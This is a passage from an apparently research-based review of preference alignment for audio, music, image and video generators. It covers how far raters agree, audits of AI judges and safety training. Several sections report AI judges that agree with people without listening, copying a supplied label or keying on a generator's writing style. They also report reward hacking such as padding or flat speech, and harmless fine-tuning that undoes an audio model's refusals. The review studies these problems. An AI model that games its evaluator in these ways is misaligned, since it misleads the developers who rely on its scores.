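People judged the soundtracks only at the end, when eight members of the researchers' own laboratory rated them from 1 to 5. The version with 8 soundtracks per video scored highest, averaging 3.92 for overall quality and 3.95 for relevance to the video. Each person gave four ratings per version, one of them for a repeated video, so each average comes from about 32 ratings. If individual ratings typically varied by 0.9 points, the margin of error would be about 0.3, even assuming all 32 were independent.

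## How reliable human judgement is in these media

Broukhim and colleagues provide the broadest review of where preference labels in audio research come from. In March 2025 they searched six leading conferences and journals, added the most-cited preprints and followed up references. A single reviewer screened 521 candidates and included 30. The team dropped "speech" as a search term because it brought in too many irrelevant papers, so they probably undercounted speech research. The search also predates many current systems.

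Half of the 30 papers are about recognizing emotion, and only nine are about generating sound. People compared clips directly in only seven papers. Eleven used labels given to each item separately, which researchers often turned into rankings afterwards. The rest used changes within a recording (three), comparisons of text answers (two), synthetic pairs (four) or no preference labels (three). Only four of the 11 papers that train a model with modern preference methods used human judgements.

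Nine of the papers show whether automatic metrics agree with listeners, and agreement depends on what the listeners judged. Speaker similarity agreed with listeners on naturalness in one study but disagreed on expressiveness in another. Word error rate agreed with them in two studies of generated speech. In a third, the generator lowered its error rate by producing slow, over-pronounced speech, which sounded less natural.

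Broukhim and colleagues also list CLAP similarity as a metric that agrees with listeners' judgements. Their evidence is BATON, where similarity and listeners' ratings both rose after training. But a metric can rise with ratings and still poorly distinguish good clips from bad ones by the same generator, which is what choosing preference pairs requires.

### When comparisons agree better than ratings

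A listener's rating of a clip with quality q can be written as

rating = a + b × q + error

where a is how generous the listener is and b is how much of the scale they use. Suppose one listener gives two clips 8 and 9, and another gives them 3 and 6. Their ratings look very different, but both prefer the second clip. In a comparison, a cancels out, and b can't change the winner as long as it is positive. Only errors and real differences in taste remain.

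Some studies combine ratings with side-by-side comparison. In *SonicCaps*, Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026) had 25 listeners rate two captions for the same clip side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. The team trusts the difference between the two ratings more than the ratings themselves, because listeners use the scale differently.

Comparisons lose much of their advantage when the two outputs are nearly equal. If each person chooses the better output with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% when p is 90%, but only 52% when p is 60%. Agreement therefore depends on how the researchers chose the pairs as well as how careful the judges were. This is why the HPD v2 annotators agreed much more often when comparing images from very unequal generators than from similar ones.

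Ratings have the same problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, analysed ratings by 14 music experts of 2,748 clips from 31 generators. They measured how well one expert's ratings matched the average of the others:

| What the expert has to rank | Rank correlation with the other experts |
|---|---|
| The 31 generators | 0.98 |
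| All clips together | 0.61 |
| Clips from the same generator | 0.25 |

One expert's judgement is enough to rank generators, but it is unreliable for deciding which of two clips from the same generator is better. Preference training usually needs this second kind of judgement, because both clips in a pair often come from the model being trained.

A comparison also doesn't record why a listener made a choice. If one listener cares about melody and another about sound quality, separate ratings can reveal this. If listeners have to choose a winner even when they hear no difference, some of the labels are guesses.

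Researchers who turn ratings into pairs have to decide how large a gap counts as a preference. In studies of emotional speech that Broukhim and colleagues review, larger gaps gave more reliable labels. But on a five-point scale, requiring a gap of more than two points made the trained model worse. Such a strict rule leaves few pairs, and only those with obvious differences.

### Agreement in four media

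The next table gives figures for captions, music, speech and images. The last column shows how often a reward model or AI judge predicted human choices in the same project.

| Medium and project | Who agreed with whom | Sample | Agreement | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, FENSE (AudioCaps) | Four raters | 1,671 pairs | Kappa 0.33 | – |
| Captions, FENSE (Clotho) | Four raters | 1,750 pairs | Kappa 0.48 | – |
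| Captions, Qualcomm | Four annotators | 250 pairs per test set | Kappa 0.41–0.45 | – |
| Music, MusicRL | Researchers and users | 156 pairs | 60% | 60% |
| Music, CMI-RewardBench | Three annotators and the original expert | 500 pairs | 75% | 78% |
| Speech, SpeechJudge | Two annotators, ties left out | From a set of 99,000 pairs | 69% | 77% |
| Images, ImageReward | Two annotators | From a set of 136,892 pairs | 65% | 65% |
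| Images, Pick-a-Pic | Experts and users | From a set of 583,747 choices | 68% | 71% |

The columns can't be compared directly. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, while the percentages include it. Model accuracy depends on which pairs the researchers kept for testing, and SpeechJudge tested its judge only on pairs where all annotators had agreed. A model's accuracy can also be higher than the rate at which two people agree with each other.

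If raters choose the two options about equally often, a kappa of 0.33 corresponds to roughly 67% raw agreement, and 0.48 to roughly 74%. With this conversion, every row falls between 60% and 75%, as does the InstructGPT labelers' 73% for text.

The table gives little support for a general rule that judging audio is inherently more subjective than judging text, as Broukhim and colleagues suggest it may be. They base this on agreement of 60% for MusicRL and about 75% for text summaries. The MusicRL figure measures how often outsiders agreed with the users who wrote the prompts, on only 156 pairs. Experts in CMI-RewardBench reached 75% on music too. Differences in the pairs, the instructions and the judges could easily explain the whole gap.

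### The time it takes to listen

Audio takes longer to judge than images. A viewer can take in two pictures at a glance and look back and forth between them, while a listener needs at least 40 seconds to hear two 20-second pieces of music, and more to replay either one. Hearing every clip in MusicRL's 300,000 pairs once would take about 3,300 hours.

Ranking saves less time with audio than with images. An annotator who ranks four pictures on one screen produces six preference pairs. Four ten-second clips take 40 seconds to hear, and the annotator has to remember the first while listening to the last. Broukhim and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore favour whichever clip they heard most recently. They recommend studying how fast-forwarding and replaying affect agreement.

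Captions are quicker to judge than generated sounds because the listener hears only one clip and reads the alternatives. Sessions run by Lahrichi and colleagues took about 15 minutes for 15 clips, including instructions, practice examples and a checklist of faults for each caption.

Shorter clips save time but can make the labels worse. In one reviewed study of emotional speech, agreement rose as the excerpts grew from one to three to five seconds. No reviewed study tested whether agreement keeps rising with longer clips.

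Asking more people about each pair takes more time. If each listener picks the better clip 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Going from one listener to three therefore triples the listening time for a gain of 8 percentage points. This calculation assumes that one clip really is better and that listeners make mistakes independently. If they have different tastes instead, more votes give a more accurate estimate of how many people prefer each clip, but they don't reveal a correct answer.

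The price of a judgement depends on more than the time it takes. SpeechJudge's judgements of short sentences read aloud cost less than Lambert's estimate for text labels. Long chatbot answers take time to read, and checking them may require expertise.

### Correcting for strict and generous listeners

The 2026 XACLE challenge tested ways to predict how well listeners think a sound matches a text. Okamoto, Takizawa and colleagues report in *XACLE Challenge 2026* that native English speakers used a scale of 0 to 10 to rate recordings and the output of eight generators. The training set has 7,500 sound-text pairs, with four ratings per pair, from a total of 2,323 listeners.

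With four ratings per pair, one unusual listener can shift the average a lot. Takano and Yoshida (2026), in *SPO-CLAPScore*, give the example of a clip with scores of 0, 8, 9 and 10, which average 6.75, or 9 without the zero. They flag a score if no other listener's score for that clip is within five points of it, and remove listeners with more than 20% of their scores flagged. This removed 2.3% of the training ratings.

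They then standardize the remaining scores:

standardized score = (score − listener's average) / listener's standard deviation

Suppose one listener's scores average 8 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If they give the same clip 9 and 6, both standardized scores are +1, because each listener rated the clip one standard deviation above their own average. Takano and Yoshida call the method standardized preference optimization. Unlike DPO, it trains a model to predict scores rather than a generator, and it doesn't use preference pairs.

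Standardization has a weakness in this dataset because the average listener gave only about 13 scores. Each listener rated all three clips for a given text, so those scores cover about four texts. If the generators happened to do well on those four, the listener's high average reflects good clips, and subtracting it removes a real difference in quality. Standardization is safer when each listener rates many randomly chosen clips.

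Takano and Yoshida report that standardization improved every metric on the validation set, with mean squared error falling from 6.71 to 3.26. But the organisers' simple baseline had an error of 4.84 on the same data, so the version without standardization was unusually badly calibrated, and the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Removing inconsistent listeners made little difference to the ranking of clips. On the test set, the rank correlation was 0.612 for models trained with those listeners included and 0.614 for models trained with them removed, though the two groups of models also differed in other ways.

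Another solution is to train only on the order of the scores. Tsutsumi, Tanaka and Shiota (2026), in *The TMU System for the XACLE Challenge*, did this and came third, with a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.33 for the baseline. Their system's squared error was twice the baseline's because nothing in the training kept its scores on the listeners' scale, but this doesn't matter for choosing the better of two clips.

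### Experts, crowds and cultures

Experts are an obvious alternative to a crowd of 2,323 people, but expertise doesn't remove disagreement, as the correlation of 0.25 within a generator shows. There is also little direct evidence on whether experts and crowds prefer the same things. The closest test is the set of 30 music pairs from TuneJury, where two developers agreed with each other more often than with the website visitors who had voted. MusicRL has a similar gap between the voters who supplied the training data and the experienced listeners who rated the result. (The study of expert supervision for speech doesn't help here, since its "experts" were recordings and a speech generator.)

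Experts and casual listeners can disagree without either being wrong, and a single preference label doesn't show whether the expert noticed a flaw or just has different taste. An audio engineer may notice distortion that a casual listener would learn to dislike after a few plays, so the engineer's label is useful even if the public doesn't share it yet. But if the engineer simply prefers a drier mix, training on that label makes the music worse for people who like reverb.

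Language and culture also affect how people judge speech. SpeechJudge's mostly Mandarin-speaking annotators agreed with each other less often about English speech than about Chinese speech. Broukhim and colleagues point out that listeners immediately associate an accent or speaking style with a region or social background, and that cultures differ in which displays of emotion seem appropriate. Most of the papers they reviewed cover only English or Mandarin. A reward model trained on one population's judgements may therefore penalize speech that another population finds natural.

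Older research on emotional speech tried to reduce disagreement between annotators by filtering their labels. Several people marked how the emotion in a recording changed over time, and researchers kept only the changes that enough of them agreed on. The filter improved the trained models, but Broukhim and colleagues found no recent work that uses it. For generated music, such a filter would remove many real differences in taste along with careless votes.

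### CLAPScore against listeners

CLAPScore replaces listeners in many of the sound-effect experiments, so it matters how closely its scores agree with theirs. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues) measured this agreement on 2,405 pairs of sound and text. About four listeners had rated how well each pair matched, from 0 to 10. To catch careless listeners, the test included deliberately mismatched pairs, and the team removed anyone who gave these an average score above 2.

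The rank correlation between CLAPScore and the listeners' ratings was only 0.280 with LAION-CLAP and 0.278 with Microsoft's version. The team then trained LAION-CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs, less than 1/300 of its original training data. The best version raised the correlation to 0.457.

| Sounds | LAION-CLAP | Human-CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.201 | 0.358 |
| AudioLDM | 0.288 | 0.589 |
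| AudioLDM 2 | 0.332 | 0.538 |
| Tango | 0.178 | 0.425 |
| Tango 2 | 0.144 | 0.310 |

Both versions of CLAP did worst on Tango 2, the only one of these generators trained on preference pairs that CLAP had selected or filtered. One would expect this if training had already removed most of the faults that CLAP can detect. The evidence is only suggestive, because the original CLAP did almost as badly on plain Tango, and correlations also fall when a generator's clips are similar in quality.

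The XACLE results also show that CLAP's vectors contain more useful information than their plain similarity captures. Of the 48 systems in the challenge, 34 used encoders from the CLAP family. Takano and Yoshida's system still computes a similarity between two vectors, but after training on listeners' scores it reached a rank correlation of 0.614. The winning system reached 0.640. The organisers don't report how well one listener's scores predict another's, so it is unclear how much further systems could improve.

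CLAP is no better at choosing between captions. In Lahrichi and colleagues' test, the difference between two captions' LAION-CLAP scores correlated at −0.07 with the difference in their ratings. A CLAP model trained on the team's new captions reached 0.32. With only 60 clips, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.25. The new model may also have benefited from a familiar style, because it was trained on the same kind of captions that listeners rated highest.

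### Judges that agree without listening

Audio-language models can also replace listeners as judges, but a model can agree with people without using the sound. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) reports that eight such models kept 60–72% of their accuracy on question-answering benchmarks without the audio. Several audits in 2026 tested whether something similar happens when these models act as judges.

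Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, tested six judges. In one experiment, the judges had to name the emotion in 240 acted recordings, with eight emotions to choose from. The team replaced the sound with a written description and changed what it contained:

| What the judge received | Accuracy across the six judges |
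|---|---|
| Audio only | 13–68% |
| Transcript and speaker details | 13% |
| The same, with a description of the acoustics | 13–19% |
| The same, with an emotion classifier's answer | 69–80% |
| The same, with a deliberately wrong answer | 0–3% |
| The wrong answer and the audio | 0–38% |

The transcript and speaker details did not help, since guessing would also achieve 13%. But when the description included the classifier's answer, five of the six judges scored exactly 80%, the same as the classifier. A developer who looked only at agreement with the correct labels would think these judges were excellent, although they had not heard the audio. Even with the audio, five judges scored 10% or less when the written answer was wrong.

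Most judges ignored a wrong label when identifying the language, because the transcript or the sound made the answer obvious. The risk of copying a wrong label was therefore highest for qualities that the judges found hard to hear.

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that simple metadata can predict human preferences almost as well as a large model. People watched video clips and chose between two written descriptions of the emotion in each clip. A small statistical model given only the length of each description and which generator had written it scored 65.8 out of 100. A judge model with 7 billion parameters and access to the video and sound scored 66.8.

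The shortcut works because every pair compared descriptions from two different generators, and some generators won much more often than others. The large judges could recognize a generator by its writing style. When people had preferred the description from the generator that usually lost, the trained judges scored only 20 to 42, worse than guessing. Using pairs from a single generator would remove this clue. TuneJury was also trained on pairs that mixed generators, so a similar shortcut could help explain why it misjudged new generators.

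For music, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no sign that model judges' agreement with experts comes from the prompt alone. They asked five open models to rate the 2,748 clips. The models' scores correlated with the experts' quality ratings at 0.11 to 0.31 with the audio, and at 0.01 to 0.05 without it. The researchers then kept the prompt but substituted another generator's clip. All five models' scores for how well the music matched the prompt followed the experts' ratings of the new clip, but only two models' scores for musical quality clearly did.

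This supports *Resonate*'s use of Qwen2.5-Omni to judge whether a sound matched its prompt. The same model's ratings of musical quality did not reflect the clip it was given. The strongest judge, Qwen3-Omni, also tended to give high quality scores to music that matched the prompt, so its quality score partly measured that match.

Asking the judges to choose between two clips did not make them reliable. When the team swapped the order of the clips, the four smaller judges still picked the same position in 69–99% of pairs. Music Flamingo chose the second clip 99% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs when it rated each clip separately, but on only 50% when it compared them directly. Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts also ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 depending on how the instruction was worded.

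Some AI judges assessed tone of voice better when they could compare two versions. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used a speech generator to voice the same words in two emotional tones and had an AI model write a suitable reply to each. Four Gemini models chose the right reply 52–55% of the time when they heard one version, and matched the replies to the versions correctly 74–84% of the time when they heard both. The models could hear the difference but rarely used it unless the contrast was explicit. Five people did the single-version task and scored from 62% to 100%, so some human listeners found it difficult too. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, found that current AI judges trail people by an average of 32 points when comparing style, speed, emphasis, age and gender in speech.

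Some of the judges' biases are human ones. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one property of a speech recording at a time and compared speech judges with 15 listeners. The figures show how often each group preferred the altered version, with ties counted as half:

| Altered version | AI judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Louder by 6 decibels | 58% | 61% |
| Wordier, with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
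| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

The AI judges preferred wordier speech much more strongly than the human listeners, whose results were compatible with no preference. A generator trained on these judges could therefore learn to produce wordier speech than people want. The listeners favoured louder clips at least as much as the judges did, although the exact size of their preference is uncertain because they heard only 12 pairs that differed in loudness. Replacing AI judges with people therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the loudness bias, but setting all clips to the same loudness before comparing them would.

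## How preference alignment differs from its use on text

Some differences between text and other media are inherent in the models. A diffusion model has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished picture, and a music generator can't decline a request in words. More votes or larger listening tests won't change this. Other differences, such as small test sets and the scarcity of safety work, exist because the field is young. The table shows typical practice in each medium.

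| Medium | What the policy outputs | Exact likelihood? | Who usually judges | Typical reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot text | Text tokens | Yes | People, reward models, AI judges, rule-based checkers | Longer answers |
| Captions | Text tokens | Yes | Automatic metrics, language models, sometimes people | Stock phrases and padding |
| Speech | Mostly audio tokens | Yes, for the tokens | Transcription programs, sometimes people | Flat delivery that is easy to transcribe |
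| Music | Audio tokens or a compressed signal | Only for tokens | Users, and reward models trained on human choices | Drift away from real music |
| Sound effects | Mostly a compressed signal | Not in practice | CLAP and audio-language models | A higher CLAPScore with no gain on other measures |
| Images | Mostly a compressed image | Not in practice | Users, annotators, and reward models trained on their choices | Glossy or photographic style, garbled text |
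| Video | Mostly a compressed video | Not in practice | Annotators, and reward models trained on their choices | Less movement |

### Tokens, paths and probabilities

Audio captioning requires almost no changes to the algorithms, because the policy still generates text. Speech and music generators that predict audio tokens can use the same formulas, but they compute the probability of a token sequence rather than of a sound. DPO therefore treats two sequences as different outputs even when they decode to clips that no listener could tell apart. The length of these sequences also complicates alignment, as does mixing them with text tokens in a spoken assistant.

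Preference alignment needs more changes to work with diffusion models. *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) adapts DPO from text to images by replacing the question with the prompt, the answer with the image, and the answer's probability with the image's probability given the prompt. That probability is difficult to compute because a diffusion model can reach the same image by countless paths, so Diffusion-DPO has to use approximations. A language model has only one path to each token sequence, because its tokens are both the steps it takes and the finished answer.

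The rebuilt loss can still make the preferred output less likely, as DPO can for text. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, limit this by weakening the push away from the rejected picture. A simplified calculation shows how. Let a be the gradient of the denoising error on the preferred picture and b the gradient on the rejected one. A small training step of size η, with the push scaled by λ, changes the preferred picture's error by about

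−η × (‖a‖² − λ a·b)

In ordinary Diffusion-DPO, λ is 1, so if ‖a‖² is 4 and a·b is 5, the error on the preferred picture rises by η. The error stays the same if λ is 0.8 and falls if λ is smaller. The two gradients often point in similar directions when the pictures are alike, which is when the safeguard matters most.

### Safety training for image generators

Preference alignment on text trains models to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. In other media, most preference training aims to improve aesthetic appeal, technical quality and how well the output matches the prompt. This difference is partly a choice of priorities, because the same algorithms can also train an image generator to avoid harmful pictures.

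*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first called SafetyDPO, made its preference pairs without human votes. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each one to remove the harm and change as little else as possible. The generator made a picture from each version. Training applied the Diffusion-DPO loss twice per pair, once with the harmful prompt and once with the safe one, with the safe picture as the winner both times. Training on the safe prompt keeps the generator good at following harmless prompts. *AlignGuard* trained a small set of added parameters for each of seven kinds of harm, then merged the sets into one.

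For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 51% to 7% on prompts like those in training. On I2P, a public set of prompts written by people, it fell from 36% to 11%. Pictures for harmless captions matched their text almost as well as before. Two image classifiers were used to identify unsafe pictures, so these figures leave out any that the classifiers missed.

The same experiment tested whether an image generator can learn to refuse. In text, the preferred answer to a harmful request is usually a polite refusal. Liu and colleagues tried two visual equivalents as the winning picture, and both worked less well than the matched safe picture:

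| Preferred picture for a harmful prompt | Unsafe pictures after training |
|---|---|
| Black image | 21% |
| Unsafe picture with a warning sign on top | 16% |
| Matched safe picture | 7% |

The order is plausible, since a matched picture differs from the rejected one mainly in the harmful part, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. When the team trained its own method on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, the unsafe share was 10%, 16%, 17% and 7%, respectively. This erratic pattern suggests that results vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports only one figure for each setting.

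*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO instead of fixed pairs. Its reward is the similarity between the picture and the prompt in a CLIP-style model. For harmful prompts, the reward instead compares the picture with a shifted prompt vector, t + 0.5v, rescaled to unit length. Here t is the original prompt's vector, and v is a "safe" direction, calculated as the difference between the average vectors of some safe and some unsafe descriptions. The reward is therefore highest for a safe picture related to what the user asked for.

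The abstract reports a fall in inappropriate pictures on I2P from 48.9% to 18.07%, and a fall in detections of exposed body parts from 646 to 15. No single model achieved both. The version with 18.07% had 31 detections, and the version with 15 detections produced 33.43% inappropriate pictures. The first is the better model because it also improved on violence and self-harm, even though it trained mainly on prompts about nudity. However, on ordinary captions, the distance between its pictures and real photographs rose from 37.35 to 52.28, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to training on synthetic images.

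They also list SafetyDPO at 19.82%, close to their own result. That figure needs checking, because it is lower than the rates they report for SafetyDPO in all five categories. The original I2P rates also differ between the two papers, at 36% and 48.9%, even though the generators are nearly identical, so comparing the headline numbers can't show which method is better.

### Video and audio

Safety training for video started with human votes. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the chatbot standard of helpful, honest and harmless answers to video, collecting 51,691 comparisons with separate votes on which video was more helpful and which was less harmful. For potentially harmful prompts, the two votes conflicted 53% of the time. A chatbot can ease this conflict by declining and offering something useful in words, but Dai and colleagues found it hard even to define a refusal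 for a video generator. When they used both kinds of score to select the highest-scoring videos for training, helpfulness changed clearly but harmlessness hardly did.

One way around the problem is to handle safety in the text prompt. In *VPO*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) left the video generator unchanged and used ordinary DPO to train a language model that rewrites the user's prompt. Some preference pairs came from GPT-4o's criticism of the rewritten prompts, and others from a reward model's scores for the finished videos. Given a request to show a bloody hospital ward, the trained rewriter described a calm ward with attentive staff.

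After DPO with both kinds of feedback, 0.6% of the rewritten prompts were unsafe, compared with 0.8% before DPO and 2.0% after DPO with video scores alone. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing only for video quality can damage safety. A manual check of videos was consistent with this, but the test had 500 prompts, so the percentages represent only 3, 4 and 10 unsafe prompts, too few to settle the matter. A rewriter's protection is also limited because anyone who runs an open generator can skip it.

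Most open video generators have no built-in safeguards, according to *Pulling The REINS* (Kundu, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). The paper's remedy adds a fixed "safe" direction to the generator's internal activations during the first half of denoising, without any preference training. Whoever runs the model can also leave this step out.

Models that take in video or sound and answer in text are closer to chatbots. *SafeVid* (2025) could therefore use standard DPO for them, with about 350,000 entries that each contain a video, a provocative question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. These models can refuse requests, but their refusals are fragile. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, the audio-language model Kimi-Audio complied with 66% of harmful requests on one benchmark. A written instruction to refuse such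 requests reduced this to zero. Sound generators have no comparable refusal behavior that an instruction could restore.

The preference training described in earlier sections for generators of sound effects, music and speech aimed at quality, taste and accuracy, not at avoiding harm. This difference from text seems to exist more because the field is young than because audio is fundamentally different. For example, a speech generator could learn from preference pairs to avoid a threatening delivery, much as image generators learned to avoid violent pictures.

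### When a machine can replace the judge

A caption can be wrong about a recording even if listeners like it, for example if it mentions a dog when there is none. A machine judge can replace people if it can process the sound itself or use reliable notes about it. Question-based rewards for long captions depend on such notes.

Evaluating music means measuring how listeners react to it. Herremans and Roy give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean retro guitar solos, techno or an orchestra. Software can confirm that a clip has a fast beat, but it can only predict whether people will enjoy it. As with TuneJury, that prediction needs new votes from listeners when new generators appear.

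Every medium, including text, has some qualities that can be checked against a correct answer and others that depend on preference. The checkable ones include a chatbot's arithmetic, the words in generated speech, and the number of cats in a picture. The humor of a joke, the intonation of speech, and the beauty of a picture depend on preference.

Harm falls somewhere in between. In *SafeSora*, GPT-4o largely agreed with crowdworkers on which kinds of harm a video contained, but its agreement on which video was better moved towards chance as it received more frames. A single frame is often enough to identify a weapon, whereas judging motion requires the whole clip. Newer models process video directly, so part of that gap was probably due to 2024 technology. But agreement among people doesn't guarantee that machines can judge harm. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested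 generated videos with sound and found that three human experts were unanimous about harm in 96% of cases, while three AI judges were unanimous in only 62%.

*Video Generation Models* points out that small errors in single frames can build up over a long video, and that reliable labels for such faults are scarce and expensive. Many of these faults can in principle be checked objectively, such as whether a person's face changes during the clip. Better automated judges could therefore replace people in detecting these faults sooner than in judging whether a scene is emotionally moving.

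### Narrower output

Preference training can make a generator's output less varied in any medium because the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r / β). Suppose a generator makes glossy and plain pictures equally often, and 62% of people prefer the glossy ones, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The ideal policy makes glossy pictures 62% of the time with β at 1, but 99.3% of the time with β at 0.1. Plain pictures nearly disappear at the lower β even though the reward model is perfectly accurate.

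*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF with PPO makes text summaries less varied, both for the same prompt and across prompts, and a study in which people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced more similar content. But in its own experiments, output after supervised fine-tuning was sometimes less varied than the target texts and sometimes more, depending on the model and the data. Further fine-tuning brought the variety closer to the target's in both cases.

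*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in images from the open generator FLUX, using 3,200 prompts for particular faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. The main reward was a later version of the Human Preference Score (HPS). A higher score means more variety in every column except faces, where a lower score does.

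| Training | Faces | Art styles | Layouts | Lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS reward | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS reward | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP rewards | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| Corrected HPS reward | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

When HPS was the only reward, Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of its score for art styles and more than half of its score for lighting and tone. Meanwhile, its HPS score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, so a developer who looked only at the reward would have seen progress.

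This measure differs slightly from the one in the text studies. Each prompt specifies the variety required, so a generator that ignores a request for a black-and-white picture loses points both for sameness and for not following instructions. Accuracy on a separate test of objects, colours and positions also fell, from 66% to 52%. Generating many pictures from one open-ended prompt would separate the two problems.

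Adding CLIP similarity as a second reward recovered much of the loss, probably because it rewards the generator for matching the requested style. The drift penalty is the more general remedy because it raises β in the calculation above, and it helped preserve variety in the original Flow-GRPO experiments. Chen and colleagues object that the penalty's strength needs tuning by trial and error and that it slows training.

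Their own remedy corrects the reward. They noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered the HPS score of an overly glossy picture. They keep the generator frozen and learn a vector b that shifts the prompt's embedding e, rather than choosing such words by hand. Apart from some rescaling, the reward then compares the picture with e + 2b. The generator trained on this reward scored better than the original FLUX in all four columns. The same team designed the benchmark and the method, so the result needs independent testing. The correction addresses only the reward model's biases. If most people do prefer glossy pictures, a generator trained on an accurate reward with a small β will still produce few pictures in other styles.

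Evidence for music is less direct, because the drift from real music after retraining on TuneJury's top-scoring clips could reflect lost variety or only a change of style. Herremans and Roy write that DPO can balance several musical goals while maintaining diversity. Researchers could test this by generating many clips for "upbeat workout music" before and after training and counting how many contain guitars, techno beats or an orchestra.
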